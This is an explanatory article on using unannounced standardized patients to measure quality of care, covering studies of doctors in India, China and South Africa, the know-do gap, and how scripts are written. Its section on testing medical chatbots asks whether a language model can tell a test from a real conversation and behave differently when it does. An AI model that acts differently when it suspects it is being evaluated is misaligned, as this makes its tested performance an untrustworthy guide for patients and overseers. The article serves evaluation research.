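# Using undercover standardized patients to evaluate medical chatbots

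## What undercover patient visits measure

In an undercover visit, a trained person with a made-up illness consults a health care provider who does not know that the visit is a test of their care. The provider may be a doctor or anyone else who treats patients, with or without a licence. The visitor, called a standardized patient, learns one scripted illness and presents it in the same way to many providers. Because researchers wrote the script, they know what the provider should have done and can count how often providers did it. Health economists use the method mostly in low- and middle-income countries, where clinics often keep poor records or none. Researchers have now begun to use it on medical chatbots, which run on large language models and answer health questions in conversation.

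### One visit, start to finish

Undercover patients typically present a case such as suspected tuberculosis. King, Das and colleagues (2019), in *How to do (or not to do)… using the standardised patient method*, advise teams to recruit experienced survey fieldworkers. Actors improvise well, but the job depends just as much on keeping to a protocol and remembering exactly what happened. Selection and training take several weeks. Recruits first answer questions about their own health, because a doctor who notices a tester's badly controlled asthma might dismiss tuberculosis. They then rehearse the script on one another and make practice visits to providers who have agreed to take part, sometimes in pairs posing as husband and wife.

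The tester opens with a line like "Doctor, I have a cough and some fever" and gives further details, such as whether they have night sweats or weight loss, only when the provider asks. The script fixes these answers. The tester declines invasive procedures with an ordinary-sounding excuse and, if the budget allows, buys every medicine the provider prescribes, so that nobody has to remember the drug names.

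Soon after the visit, the tester fills in a structured questionnaire, alone or with a supervisor, about the length of the consultation, the questions and examinations, the advice and the treatment. Testers could misremember the visit, but Wiseman, Lagarde and colleagues (2019), in *Using unannounced standardised patients to obtain data on quality of care*, cite an Indian study in which testers carried hidden audio recorders and the recordings confirmed their reports.

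Researchers score the answers against a checklist of the questions and examinations that guidelines call for in that case. They also score them against correct management, which they define before the visits as a particular test, treatment or referral. For suspected tuberculosis, for example, a clinic with a laboratory should order a test, and a small clinic without one should refer the patient to a place that can do the test.

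### From medical school to the Indian clinic

The method was first used for teaching. In 1963 the neurologist Howard Barrows recruited a woman at the University of Southern California to play "Patty Dugger", a paraplegic patient with multiple sclerosis whom Barrows modelled on a real patient at Los Angeles County Hospital. Many colleagues found the idea too "Hollywood", according to I.M. Matters' *The role of a lifetime in medical education* (2018). Barrows called the performer a simulated patient and held that a skilled clinician should be unable to detect the simulation. The word "standardized" came later, when schools started using such patients to examine students as well as to teach them, according to the Association of Standardized Patient Educators (ASPE). Canada added them to its medical licensing examination in 1992, and the United States did the same for graduating medical students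 in 2004.

A student in an examination knows that the patient is acting. Researchers in North America and Europe went further and sent standardized patients unannounced to practising doctors, mostly in general practice. In 2012, Jishnu Das, a World Bank economist, and colleagues published the first study to do this with a large, representative sample of a population's providers. Their 22 standardized patients made 926 visits to 305 providers in Delhi and in rural Madhya Pradesh, a state in central India.

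Each tester had 150 hours of training, according to Adam Wagstaff in the World Bank's *Shocking facts about primary health care in India, and their implications*. The team chose three conditions that are common, have official treatment checklists and can be presented without visible symptoms: unstable angina (chest pain that warns of a heart attack), asthma, and dysentery in a child said to be at home, with the tester posing as the parent. In Madhya Pradesh, the researchers found out which providers rural households used and drew a sample of providers to match. In Delhi, they used a convenience sample, so the results may not hold for the whole city.

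Consultations averaged 3.6 minutes, according to the Harvard School of Public Health's *In Urban and Rural India, Study Identifies Harmful and Unnecessary Practices*. In Madhya Pradesh, providers gave a diagnosis in only a third of visits, and 12% of those diagnoses were fully correct, so about one visit in 25 produced a fully correct diagnosis. Providers did better at treatment, prescribing the right one in 30% of visits in Madhya Pradesh and 46% in Delhi. Unqualified providers asked fewer of the recommended questions than qualified ones but were no less likely to prescribe correctly.

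Wagstaff, who was sceptical at first, came to think that bad acting by the testers did not explain such poor results, partly because providers who kept closest to the checklist also reached the right diagnosis more often. If the testers had been unconvincing, closer questioning should have led providers away from the scripted illness. King and colleagues counted 45 studies of this kind in health facilities in low- and middle-income countries by the end of 2016, covering 17 conditions.

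Economists and sociologists had used a similar method, the audit study, for years. In hiring audits, Neumark and Rich explain, fake candidates of different races or ethnic groups interview for jobs, and researchers compare how employers treat them. Other teams send testers to ask about flats for rent. *Field Experiments on Discrimination* (Bertrand and Duflo, 2016) reviews this literature. These audits vary the visitor, whereas most patient studies hold the visitor constant and compare providers. The two designs are easy to combine. Researchers in Lima, for example, have varied the apparent ethnicity of standardized patients who asked for family planning.

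### Five ways to measure care

Undercover visits are slow to set up and involve deception, so the case for them depends on what the alternatives miss.

| Method | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Vignette (a hypothetical case that the provider knows to be a test) | What the provider knows how to do | What the provider does with a patient |
| Direct observation | Real consultations, for almost any condition | Care without an observer in the room; the true illness, unless a second clinician re-examines the patient |
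| Medical records | Past care in large numbers, where clinics keep good files | Anything nobody wrote down; whether the recorded diagnosis was right |
| Exit interview | The patient's experience, including rudeness | Technical steps that patients do not notice or remember |
| Undercover visit | What an unsuspecting provider does about a known illness | Long-term care, visible disease, the choices real patients make |

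Observation suffers from the Hawthorne effect, in which people change their behaviour because they know someone is watching. Vignettes share this weakness, and a doctor may also know the right answer but not act on it, which economists call the know-do gap. Exit interviews depend on what patients notice and remember. *Comparing the use of direct observation, standardized patients and exit interviews* (Aujla, Chen and colleagues, 2020) found that patients remember a question about blood in the stool far better than whether the health worker washed their hands. Interviews with health workers are no more reliable. In a Malawian study of sexually transmitted diseases, 33% of health workers mentioned unprompted that they advise patients to finish their treatment and 100% said so when probed, but observers recorded the advice in 65% of cases.

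Researchers disagree about how well undercover visits measure quality of care. Kwan, Daniels and colleagues (2019), in *Use of standardised patients for healthcare quality research*, call them the accepted gold standard, while Aujla and colleagues reject that label for every method they reviewed. In the two studies that directly compared standardized patients with observation, agreement on single items ranged from 37% to 95%. Undercover reports tended to record correct care as often as observation did, or less often, as one would expect if providers try harder when observed. But the two methods covered different consultations, so the differences may come from the patients. The gold-standard claim is reasonable only for measuring how an unsuspecting provider handles a first visit for a known illness. It does not extend to courtesy over a course of treatment, or to childbirth.

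The cost per visit depends heavily on scale. Aujla and colleagues cite estimates of 60 to 150 US dollars per visit in an Indian project with about 8,000 visits, and 900 to 1,000 dollars per visit in a South African project with about 400.

### Why the illness must be known and the case identical

Undercover patients present a scripted illness, so researchers know what treatment the patient should receive. With a real patient, an observer often lacks this information. For example, antibiotics given for a sore throat are useless if the infection is viral but may be essential if the patient also has pneumonia, and an observer who sees only the prescription cannot tell which is true. The doctor's own diagnosis is not a reliable guide, because Kwan and colleagues report that fewer than half of diagnoses are correct in most standardized-patient studies. Scripting the illness lets researchers separately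 count misdiagnosis, missing treatment and unnecessary care (tests or medicines that the condition does not require), all of which can occur in one visit. In Nairobi, providers told testers with the symptoms of a heart attack that they had pneumonia, gave them no aspirin, and gave them antibiotics.

Identical cases solve a different problem. Very sick patients may seek out the best-trained doctors, and poor patients may have access only to bad ones. A good doctor with very sick patients can then look worse on paper than a mediocre doctor with healthy ones. Kwan and colleagues write the problem as a regression:

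Quality = α + β × Provider + γ × Patient + δ × Facility + ε

Here "Quality" is a result of a visit, such as correct treatment, β measures how much it changes with a trait of the provider, such as training, and ε covers everything unmeasured. With real patients, ε includes how ill each person was. If sicker patients tend to choose different doctors, the estimate of β includes part of the effect of illness. Hospitals try to adjust for this with data that poorer health systems rarely have. Undercover visits avoid the problem because every provider sees the same case. Researchers can also measure the effect of a single detail by varying it, for instance by having only some testers ask for antibiotics.

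This method works only if different testers play the case the same way. Wiseman and colleagues note that in a large tuberculosis study in India, the testers' age, gender, height and weight predicted almost none of the variation in care.

### Limits

Healthy testers cannot fake a wound, a pregnancy or a fever that a thermometer would confirm, so undercover visits cannot assess antenatal care or delivery. They can still assess how providers handle some conditions that testers don't have, such as malaria. King's *Mystery shoppers for healthcare providers* describes how testers can report a fever, say they suspect malaria, and record whether the provider offers a test and whether the result is correctly negative.

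Most studies also stop after a single visit, which rules out chronic disease and may be unfair to doctors who work in stages. An American study of gastritis and hip pain found better care across two successive consultations than in the first alone. Das, Daniels and colleagues (2022), in *Simulated patients and their reality*, tested this in Delhi by sending tuberculosis testers back to 16 providers whenever the provider asked them to return. The testers reported no improvement each time. Some providers did not recognize a person they had seen two or three days before, and many repeated the same medicines and added another. Only two of the 16 providers moved towards a chest X-ray without prompting after not mentioning one at the start. The sample is small and from one city, but a second consultation seems to add little where consultations last a few minutes.

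A subtler limit is that testers' scripts state the relevant facts directly, while many real patients are confused about their symptoms or leave out what matters. An undercover visit may therefore make the provider look better than they would with real patients. Das and colleagues answer that testers don't need to imitate real patients, since the aim is to draw a real response from the provider under conditions the researcher controls. This argument holds for comparing providers with one another, but it is weaker for estimating how often actual patients get the right treatment, because some failures may result partly from how patients describe their symptoms.

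Deception also raises a question of consent. Some teams ask providers for consent months ahead and give only a broad window for the visit; others obtain a waiver from an ethics committee. Asking first can bias the sample, since providers who know that their care is poor may refuse.

### How researchers usually test medical chatbots

The usual tests of medical chatbots resemble written exams more than undercover visits. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (McKinney, Vu and colleagues, 2026) starts with multiple-choice collections such as MedQA, whose questions follow the style of the US medical licensing examination. These tests are inexpensive and easy to compare, but they measure recall of facts more than usefulness in practice, and the questions may have been in a model's training data. Broader collections such as MedHELM cover 121 clinical tasks, including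 writing notes and answering patients' messages. Researchers also give chatbots written vignettes and ask for a diagnosis or advice on how urgently to seek care. Each vignette presents the whole case in one message, including the facts a doctor would have had to ask for.

Simulated conversations restore some of the chatbot's need to ask questions. The patient is played by either a human actor or a patient simulator, which is a language model given a written case to act out. McKinney and colleagues caution that simulated users must themselves be validated. Clinicians or a second language model then score the conversation, and a model used as a judge can favour answers from models in its own family.

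Undercover tests of chatbots, like those of clinics, use a known illness and a standard fixed in advance. Record-keeping is easier with a chatbot because a saved transcript replaces the tester's memory. A typed consultation cannot include a physical examination, and correct management is judged by what the chatbot recommends, since it cannot draw blood or hand over pills.

Sampling a chatbot differs from sampling the 305 Indian providers, who were different people. A chatbot is one system, but it can answer the same message differently from one run to the next, and its maker may update it without notice. A chatbot study therefore needs repeated trials, each a complete conversation between a tester and the chatbot, which serve partly the same purpose as the sample of doctors in a clinic study.

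Two parts of the method are harder to apply to chatbots, and anyone auditing ERNIE Bot, ChatGPT or DeepSeek has to resolve both. First, an undercover visit depends on the doctor believing that the tester is a patient. Researchers must therefore find out whether a language model can distinguish a test from an ordinary conversation, and whether its answers change when it can. Second, testers describe their symptoms clearly. A doctor can notice that a vague patient is breathless and ask again, but a chatbot in a typed exchange has only the words the person typed. A tester who describes symptoms too well may therefore hide more problems in a chatbot test than in a clinic visit.

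## What doctors know and what they do

A doctor who mishandles an undercover patient may not know the right treatment, or may know it and not give it. Training can fix ignorance but does little for a doctor who could already pass the exam. To separate the two, researchers present the same case to the same providers as an undercover visit and as a vignette, and subtract one result from the other:

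Know-do gap = share correct in vignettes − share correct in undercover visits

Providers' answers to a vignette and their actions in an undercover visit must be judged by the same standard of correct management. For example, *Use of standardised patients to assess quality of tuberculosis care* (Das, Kwan and colleagues, 2015) compared what 69 providers in Delhi did in each setting for a case of suspected tuberculosis. Fifty ordered a chest X-ray or a sputum test (a laboratory test of coughed-up mucus) in the vignette, but only 7 did in the undercover visit, a gap of 62 percentage points.

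The gap can be small even when care is bad. If no doctor in a district knows or gives the right treatment, the gap is zero. It is negative when providers do better with patients than in the test. Researchers can calculate the same gap for a chatbot, but they developed the measure for people, and its weaknesses are easiest to see in studies of people.

### Why the visit comes first

Researchers usually send the undercover patient first and give the doctor the vignette weeks or months later. If the vignette came first, a doctor asked about a hypothetical man with a cough, fever and night sweats might think of tuberculosis when the next patient with a cough came in, or might guess that this patient was undercover. A consultation that seemed ordinary is less likely to affect the doctor's answers to a vignette much later.

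For the vignette, two interviewers visit the doctor. One plays the patient and answers from the script the undercover tester used, while the other gives instructions and writes down what the doctor asks and recommends. They tell the doctor to proceed as with a real patient.

Meng, Wang and colleagues (2022) used the reverse order in *The know-do gap in quality of health for chronic non-communicable diseases*. They gave village and township providers in Sichuan vignettes on diabetes and angina, then sent testers a month later. At township health centres, 48% of providers diagnosed diabetes in the vignette and 2% did so in the visits, so if the vignette alerted them to diabetes, it made very little difference to their diagnoses. For angina the figures were almost equal, at 24% and 26%. That result is harder to interpret, because the vignette might have helped some providers recognize angina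 in the visit.

### The paired studies

Studies of tuberculosis and childhood diarrhea in India and China found the largest gaps between what doctors know and what they do. The Delhi pilot used a convenience sample of private providers, many of whom had trained in alternative medicine or had no formal training.

Sylvia, Xue and colleagues (2017) sampled more systematically in *Tuberculosis detection and the challenges of integrated care in rural China*. They chose one largely rural prefecture in each of three provinces, then randomly selected counties, township health centres and village clinics. Their testers completed 274 visits. A few weeks later, interviewers gave the vignette to the village and township doctors. The team counted a referral as correct because no village clinic had an X-ray machine. The gap between vignettes and visits was 45 percentage points (95% confidence interval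 37 to 53). Daniels, Kwan and colleagues (2019), in *Lessons on the quality of tuberculosis diagnosis from standardized patients*, counted only X-rays and sputum tests as correct in the same study and found a gap of 47 points.

*The Know-Do Gap in Quality of Health Care* (Mohanan, Vera-Hernández and colleagues, 2015) studied 340 practitioners in the Indian state of Bihar. Four-fifths of them had no medical degree. Every practitioner answered vignettes about a two-year-old with diarrhea and a child with severe pneumonia. The researchers then compared these answers with what the practitioners did when visited by an undercover man posing as the father of a sick child at home. They randomly assigned 178 practitioners to a father describing diarrhea and 162 to a father describing pneumonia. The main treatment for the diarrhea case is oral rehydration salts (ORS), a cheap mixture of sugar and salts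 that parents dissolve in water to prevent dehydration.

In *Quality of care for tuberculosis and HIV in the private health sector*, Boffa, Moyo and colleagues (2021) studied better-trained doctors, private general practitioners (GPs) in Durban and Cape Town. Their testers made 511 visits to 212 GPs. Afterward, a random quarter of the GPs answered a vignette matching one of the cases, a patient with typical tuberculosis symptoms who also has HIV. The comparison between the GPs' vignette answers and what they did during the visits covers 49 GPs.

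| Place and case | What counted as correct | Vignettes | Visits | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delhi, tuberculosis | X-ray or sputum test | 72% | 10% | 62 |
| Rural China, tuberculosis | Test or referral | 81% | 36% | 45 |
| Bihar, child diarrhea | ORS, with or without other drugs | 72% | 17% | 55 |
| Bihar, child pneumonia | Antibiotics and no harmful drugs | 9% | 13% | −4 |
| South Africa, tuberculosis | Test or referral to a public clinic | 80% | 43% | 37 |
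| South Africa, HIV | Test or referral to a public clinic | 55% | 37% | 18 |

In Bihar, the gap between what practitioners knew about treating diarrhea and what they did depends heavily on the standard for correct treatment. Mohanan and colleagues defined correct treatment as ORS without unnecessary or harmful drugs. Only 3.5% of practitioners met that standard in the vignette and none did in the visits, a gap of 3.5 points. The gap is 55 points if any prescription that includes ORS counts as correct. Most practitioners knew that a child with diarrhea needs ORS, but not that the child could do without antibiotics. So practitioners both lacked knowledge and failed to use what they knew, and the choice of standard determines which problem looks larger.

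Practitioners knew so little about pneumonia that they had hardly any knowledge to put into practice. The 13% is an upper bound, because severe pneumonia calls for a hospital referral and the team had no data on referrals. The HIV gap in South Africa is smaller than the tuberculosis gap partly because fewer GPs gave the right answer in the vignette. With only 49 GPs, the confidence interval for the HIV gap runs from −1 to 38 points, so there may be no gap.

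### Where vignettes came close to practice

Vignettes reflected practice more closely in American studies. Peabody and colleagues (2000), in *Comparison of vignettes, standardized patients, and chart abstraction*, sent undercover patients with eight cases to 20 physicians at two Veterans Affairs medical centres, gave the physicians matching vignettes, and scored the medical records of the visits. The physicians met 76% of the quality criteria in the visits, 71% in the vignettes and 66% according to the records, so the vignettes slightly understated what they did. Their vignette answers did not seem to depend on whether they had already seen an undercover patient with the same case. A larger follow-up at four sites found 73%, 68% and 63%, according to the University of California, San Francisco (2004).

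Peabody's results probably differ from those of the Asian studies partly because of scoring. Peabody's team averaged many small criteria covering history, examination, diagnosis and treatment, whereas the tuberculosis studies looked at one decision. An average can hide a large gap between knowledge and practice in the decision that matters. In Bihar, practitioners asked just under three diagnostic questions on average in both the diarrhea vignette and the visit, although the two lists of questions differed. A score based on the number of questions would have shown almost no gap, even though the share giving ORS fell from 72% in the vignette to 17% in the visit.

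The setting also differs. The American physicians worked in large medical centres, some of them as trainees. *Validation of a New Method for Testing Provider Clinical Quality*, a paper on testing care in rural clinics, accepts vignettes as a measure of knowledge but considers them much weaker as a measure of practice. It raises this concern especially for practitioners who work alone with little oversight, as is common in much of rural Bihar. Because the American and Asian studies differ in both scoring and setting, comparing them cannot show which difference matters more.

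Similar averages also don't show whether a vignette can identify the better doctors. If half the doctors did better on paper and half did better in practice, the averages would match, but the vignette would be useless for judging any one doctor. Rethans, Sturmans and colleagues tested this in the Netherlands in *Does competence of general practitioners predict their performance?* (1991). Undercover patients visited GPs with a headache, diarrhea, shoulder pain or a request for a diabetes check-up. Five months later, 34 of the GPs came to a medical school and saw the same four cases, played by different people. This time the GPs knew it was a test. The researchers told them to do their best and gave them no time limit.

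The GPs carried out an average of 82 actions across the four cases in the test, against 55 in their own practices. They also took longer, 56 minutes instead of 39. But only about 12 of the 27 additional actions were required by Dutch guidelines, and 11 were superfluous. Required actions made up 68% of what the GPs did in practice and 60% of what they did in the test.

The correlation between GPs' totals in the test and in practice was −0.04, so the test did not predict which GPs did more with patients. Rethans and colleagues found a better predictor by dividing each GP's share of required actions by the length of the consultation. This measure had a correlation of 0.45 between the two settings, and they concluded that competence does predict performance once efficiency and time are taken into account. That conclusion seems too generous, because the share of required actions had a correlation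 of only 0.08 on its own, while consultation time had a correlation of 0.49. The combined measure may mostly show that doctors who are quick in a test are also quick with patients.

In an earlier Dutch study, *Simulated patients in general practice*, Rethans and van Boven (1987) sent testers posing as patients with a urinary tract infection to 48 GPs, then gave the GPs a written version of the case two months later. Overall scores were similar, but the GPs proposed more unnecessary actions on paper. In both Dutch studies, then, some of what looks like extra knowledge in a test is activity that a good doctor would skip with a patient. A checklist that gives credit for every question will count skipping it as a know-do gap.

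### Why doctors do less than they know

Low effort is the simplest explanation for the gap between knowledge and practice. In Bihar, the average visit for a child's diarrhea lasted 1.6 minutes. *The "Know-Do" gap in primary medical care* (Das and Mohpal, 2016) compared how doctors in rural Madhya Pradesh treated asthma, unstable angina and a child's dysentery in vignettes and in visits. Doctors with a standard medical degree chose exactly the right treatment in 31% of vignettes and gave it in 19% of visits. In 115 of the paired cases, the doctor chose exactly the right treatment in the vignette. In the matching visits, doctors gave the right treatment 25 times, too much treatment 46 times and the wrong treatment 44 times.

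Crowded waiting rooms do not seem to explain why doctors do less than they know how to do, at least in rural China. Sylvia and colleagues' testers found an average of about one other patient waiting at township health centres and 0.5 at village clinics. Laziness also seems an odd explanation for private doctors' behaviour. In Madhya Pradesh, private doctors who asked more questions charged higher fees, so cutting the consultation short should cost them money.

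Profit may lead some doctors to give extra drugs, but it does not seem to be the main cause. Many providers in India sell the medicines they recommend, and they earn nearly twice as much from antibiotics as from ORS. In China, a clinic that depends on drug sales has a reason to keep a patient whom it should refer. Chinese doctors prescribed antibiotics in 61% of the undercover tuberculosis visits, and the rate was 24 percentage points lower in the vignettes. But if profit were the main cause, doctors who overtreat would typically know the right treatment and sell more than that. Das and Mohpal found this in about one in eight pairs of vignettes and visits, with little difference between public and private doctors. Much more often, doctors recommended too much treatment in both the vignette and the visit, which suggests that they believed in it.

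Missing equipment accounts for some failures. Chinese township centres with an X-ray machine and someone to run it managed 46% of tuberculosis patients correctly, compared with 28% at centres without. Better-equipped centres may also have better doctors, so the machine may explain only part of the 18-point difference. Doctors without a machine could still have referred the patient, and the vignettes showed that most of them knew this.

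Doctors may also hold back because of what they think the patient wants or can afford. In South Africa, 43% of the surveyed GPs said they would manage patients who pay cash differently from insured ones, and all the testers paid cash. A GP who thinks a patient would struggle to pay for a test may treat the cough and wait, even though the GP could send the patient to a public clinic for a free one.

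### Separating three causes by experiment

Comparisons like these cannot isolate a cause, because a clinic that sells drugs differs from other clinics in many ways. In *What Drives Poor Quality of Care for Child Diarrhea?*, Wagner, Mohanan and colleagues (2024) therefore varied the suspected causes directly. Testers posing as the father of a two-year-old with diarrhea visited 2,282 private clinics and pharmacies once each, in 253 towns in Karnataka and Bihar. Before the study, 86% of providers had said they would give such a child ORS, according to NIH's *Identifying barriers to life-saving diarrhea care* (2024).

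The researchers randomly assigned each provider to one of four versions of the father, with about 570 visits for each. The first father asked for ORS, and the second asked for antibiotics. The third expressed no preference and was ready to buy what the provider recommended. The fourth also expressed no preference but said he would get the medicine elsewhere. Under the trial's registered plan, *What Drives Poor Care for Child Diarrhea?* (2021), the fourth father explains that an uncle owns a drug shop but knows little about treatment, so the father wants a professional's advice. He still pays any consultation fee, but the provider earns nothing from selling him a drug. Comparing his visits with the third father's therefore isolates the effect of the profit motive.

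To test the effect of missing stock, the team also gave a six-week supply of ORS to providers in a randomly chosen half of the towns. Assigning whole towns kept providers from passing free packets to neighbours in the comparison group.

| What the researchers changed | Effect on the share giving ORS | Estimated share of underprescribing explained |
|---|---|---|
| Father asks for ORS | +27 points (28% to 55%) | 42% |
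| Provider receives a supply of ORS | +7 points; +17 at clinics that sell medicine | 6% |
| Provider cannot profit from the sale | No average effect; +9 points at pharmacies | 5% |

The last column combines the size of each effect with how common the problem is. Running out of ORS matters a good deal at a clinic that sells medicine, but it explains little overall if most clinics have ORS in stock. Providers' beliefs about what patients want explain more because they are so widespread. On average, providers thought 18% of their patients wanted ORS. But in household surveys, parents named it more often than any other treatment, and about half preferred it.

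The experiment is the best evidence available on the causes of a know-do gap, and it suggests that profit matters much less than many critics of private medicine assume. The 42% is less certain than the 27 points, because a father who asks for ORS may do more than correct the provider's belief about what he wants. He may also remind the provider that ORS exists, or seem like a customer who would notice bad advice. Even when the father asked for ORS, 45% of providers did not give it. The three causes together leave nearly half of the underprescribing unexplained.

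Providers' beliefs about parents also have some basis. Zwisler, Simpson and Moodley (2013), in *Treatment of diarrhea in young children*, surveyed 404 Indian caregivers and found that 62% ranked antibiotics as the strongest medicine for diarrhea, while 23% ranked ORS first. The two surveys do not contradict each other, because a parent can think antibiotics are stronger and still prefer ORS for a small child. But a provider could easily mistake the first belief for a preference for antibiotics.

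The results may not apply to other illnesses. ORS is cheap and the parent can take it home, but suspected tuberculosis calls for a test, which may cost the patient money and require a second trip.

### Does the gap measure what it claims to?

Doctors can appear more knowledgeable in a vignette than in an ordinary consultation. Interviewers often remove obstacles that doctors would face with a real patient. In a tuberculosis vignette used in Bihar, from *Providers' knowledge of diagnosis and treatment of tuberculosis using vignettes*, interviewers told providers that the hypothetical patient would take every test and medicine and come back if asked. A doctor who recommends an X-ray for this patient might reasonably doubt that a real labourer with a cough would pay for one. Doctors may also say what they think the interviewer wants to hear, a concern that *Quality of tuberculosis care by pharmacies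 in low- and middle-income countries* raises about pharmacists' reports of their own work.

Knowing that they are being tested also gives doctors a clue to the diagnosis. Most people with two or three weeks of cough and fever do not have tuberculosis, as Sylvia and colleagues point out, and a doctor who sees many patients with coughs may not think of it. But a doctor given a prepared case by two interviewers can guess that the answer is something more serious than a chest infection.

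In the South African visits, correct management of tuberculosis seemed to depend heavily on whether the GP suspected it. GPs managed it correctly in 43% of visits when the tester reported only typical symptoms, 69% when the tester mentioned earlier, unfinished tuberculosis treatment, and 85% when the tester brought a laboratory report showing the disease. Most of these GPs evidently knew how to manage tuberculosis and were willing to do so once they thought of it. If a vignette makes doctors think of tuberculosis, part of the know-do gap is a failure to recognize the disease without a hint. Training might fix that failure, but more effort or better incentives might not.

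An undercover visit can also understate a doctor's skill. Dutch GPs completed 34% of the required actions in the diabetes check-up, against 58% to 69% for the other three complaints. They explained that because diabetes is chronic, they would normally gather the information over several consultations. Testers also look healthy. About half of the South African GPs said they would consider HIV in a patient with visible weight loss, which no tester had. Boffa and colleagues reply that patients often lack such signs early in the disease, when diagnosis helps most.

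Return visits cannot explain most of the tuberculosis gap in rural China, because only 11% of village and township doctors asked the tester to come back. Even if those doctors had all missed the case at first and would have managed it correctly the next time, the gap would shrink from 45 percentage points to 34.

Expecting a return visit is an even weaker excuse for giving the wrong drugs. About a quarter of the Bihar practitioners asked the father to bring in the child with diarrhea, but 93% prescribed something straight away. In the visits, 72% gave potentially harmful drugs and no ORS, compared with 21% in the vignettes.

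## Writing a case the tester can repeat

Undercover testers and the interviewers who present vignettes usually work from the same script, so a flaw in it can distort both of the measurements that are compared to find the know-do gap. Two dozen people must be able to play the same patient from that script hundreds of times without helping the doctor. The example below is a tuberculosis case that researchers piloted in Delhi and have since used in China, Kenya and South Africa.

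### Choosing the illness and the right answer

The tester is healthy, so the doctor must be able to suspect the illness from the tester's answers alone. Tuberculosis is suitable because a cough lasting more than two weeks, with fever, night sweats and weight loss, is reason enough to order a test, whatever the doctor hears through a stethoscope. In *How to do (or not to do)… using the standardised patient method*, King and colleagues rule out any illness that would get the tester admitted to hospital.

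A case sometimes needs fewer symptoms in one setting than in another. *Tuberculosis care quality in urban Nigeria* left fever out of the case for visits to private laboratories, because staff there might have drawn blood to test for malaria or typhoid. Testers at the laboratories reported only a cough and asked for a test, as laboratory customers normally do.

National guidelines settle most of what counts as correct management, but not how strict the standard should be. King and colleagues analyzed 765 visits in India to providers without a medical degree. Providers managed 17.0% of the visits correctly if they only had to ask for a tuberculosis test, but 0.9% if they also had to avoid unnecessary and harmful drugs and discuss the outlook with the patient. Either standard is defensible, so researchers have to choose between them before the visits, not after seeing the results.

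Outside experts check both the case and the standard. *Variations in the quality of tuberculosis care in urban India* (Kwan, Daniels and colleagues, 2018), a large study in Mumbai and Patna, used a panel of clinicians, economists, anthropologists and specialists in tuberculosis guidelines. The panel chose a lenient standard that did not penalize unnecessary drugs.

### What the tester says

"Doctor, I have a cough that is not getting better," the tester begins in the classic case, "and some fever too." Testers give all other details, including the length of the cough (two to three weeks), the night sweats and the weight loss, only if asked.

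Small changes to the opening can give away most of the case. In *Standardised patient study to assess tuberculosis case detection*, which covered pharmacies in Vietnam, the tester began by saying how long the illness had lasted, mentioned the lost appetite and weight and a cough medicine that had not worked, and then asked for medicines. People may talk to pharmacists this way, but it gives the pharmacist most of the history without a single question. The results are therefore weak evidence of how well pharmacists take a history, and they are hard to compare with results from the shorter opening.

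Testers learn a lot about the disease in training and, according to King and colleagues, are tempted to nudge the doctor towards diagnosing it. Trainers have to explain why testers must not do this. Comparisons between studies show that how much information a tester gives strongly affects the treatment the doctor gives.

The script also includes a short biography that gives the tester's age, job and family and describes how the illness began. Trainees are good at finding mistakes in it. A draft in Tanzania had every tester say they had never had an HIV test, until the trainees pointed out that a woman with children would almost certainly have had one during pregnancy. In villages, testers also need a reason to be there, such as looking for crops or livestock to buy. One team improvised and told a provider that they were government agents, and providers caught some of its members.

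The patient's appearance also matters, up to a point. *Can patients improve the quality of care they receive?*, a study in Senegal, used very slim men without a "healthy glow" to suggest weight loss, but did not have them fake a cough. Before the real visits, researchers try the case on practising doctors, as Boffa and colleagues did in South Africa, and script answers to any unexpected questions.

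One way to check whether a case is repeatable is to present it to the same doctor twice. In Patna, Kwan and colleagues made 109 visits to providers who had already seen a different tester play the classic case. Providers made the same choice about any given action, such as ordering an X-ray, in about 75% of pairs of visits. That agreement is decent but not overwhelming, since a provider who decided whether to prescribe antibiotics by coin toss would make the same choice both times in half of pairs.

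### Three variants of the tuberculosis case

The Mumbai and Patna study added three versions of the patient, which differ mainly in how much diagnostic work someone else has already done.

| Case | What the tester brings or reveals | Correct management |
|---|---|---|
| Classic | Two to three weeks of cough and fever, no earlier care | Sputum test, chest X-ray or referral |
| Abnormal X-ray | A week of antibiotics that did not help, and an X-ray suggesting tuberculosis | Sputum test, chest X-ray or referral |
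| Positive sputum test | Nearly a month of cough, and a hospital report showing tuberculosis | Referral, or standard four-drug treatment from a qualified doctor |
| Earlier unfinished treatment | A cough that has come back a year after treatment; admits to having stopped early, if asked | Test for drug resistance, or referral |

Testers who carried an X-ray or a report told the doctor that they did not understand it. The variants could therefore be used to test whether money was the only reason for bad care. If it were, the X-ray or report should make no difference. A private doctor who cared only about income could ignore it, sell the patient some cough syrup and expect another visit next week, without the patient realizing that anything was wrong.

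Daniels and colleagues found that every type of provider ordered more tuberculosis tests when the tester carried a positive sputum report. Among providers who saw both cases, the odds of a referral were almost nine times as high with the report as with the classic case, even though a referral usually means losing the customer. They conclude that money cannot be the whole explanation and that something keeps doctors from recognizing the disease.

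The comparison has two weaknesses. The classic patient always came first, so the order of the visits could have affected the results. Also, more testing doesn't necessarily mean better care when the patient already has a positive test. Doctors recommended a chest X-ray in 56% of those visits, but the correct step was to treat or refer.

A small experiment avoids the problem of order. Kwan and colleagues randomly assigned qualified doctors in Mumbai to see the patient with unfinished treatment, who either carried a positive sputum report or did not. Doctors managed the case correctly in 29% of visits without the report and 48% with it, though with about 50 visits in each group the difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.057). The report also increased prescriptions of the standard tuberculosis drugs, which are wrong for a patient whose disease may be resistant to them, from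 2% to 18%. Some doctors apparently saw "tuberculosis" on the report and didn't inquire further, since they asked detailed questions about the earlier treatment in only 38% of the visits with a report.

The argument from motive is also incomplete. Even a greedy doctor has a reason to act on a positive report, because the patient can show it to another doctor.

The result therefore rules out only the simplest version of the profit explanation. Profit can strongly affect whether doctors prescribe unnecessary drugs. Kwan and colleagues' 2019 review describes an experiment in Beijing, where hospital doctors received a share of pharmacy sales. Testers posing as patients with a viral sore throat were prescribed antibiotics, which do not help, in 85% of visits. When testers indicated they would buy their medicines elsewhere, the figure fell to 14%.

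### A clue in the patient's life

The facts that matter in the tuberculosis scripts are medical. Saul Weiner, Alan Schwartz and colleagues wrote American cases in which the decisive fact could also be about money or family. They call it a contextual error when a doctor overlooks such a fact and plans care that will not work for that patient.

Health Data Management's *Are Contextual Errors Really A Mystery?* describes two of the patients. A 43-year-old man has worsening asthma despite an expensive brand-name inhaler, and mentions that things have been tough since he lost his job. Raising the dose won't help if he cannot afford the inhaler. A woman about to have a hip replacement says she is looking forward to taking better care of her adult son, who has muscular dystrophy. She is his only carer, so someone else will have to look after him while she recovers.

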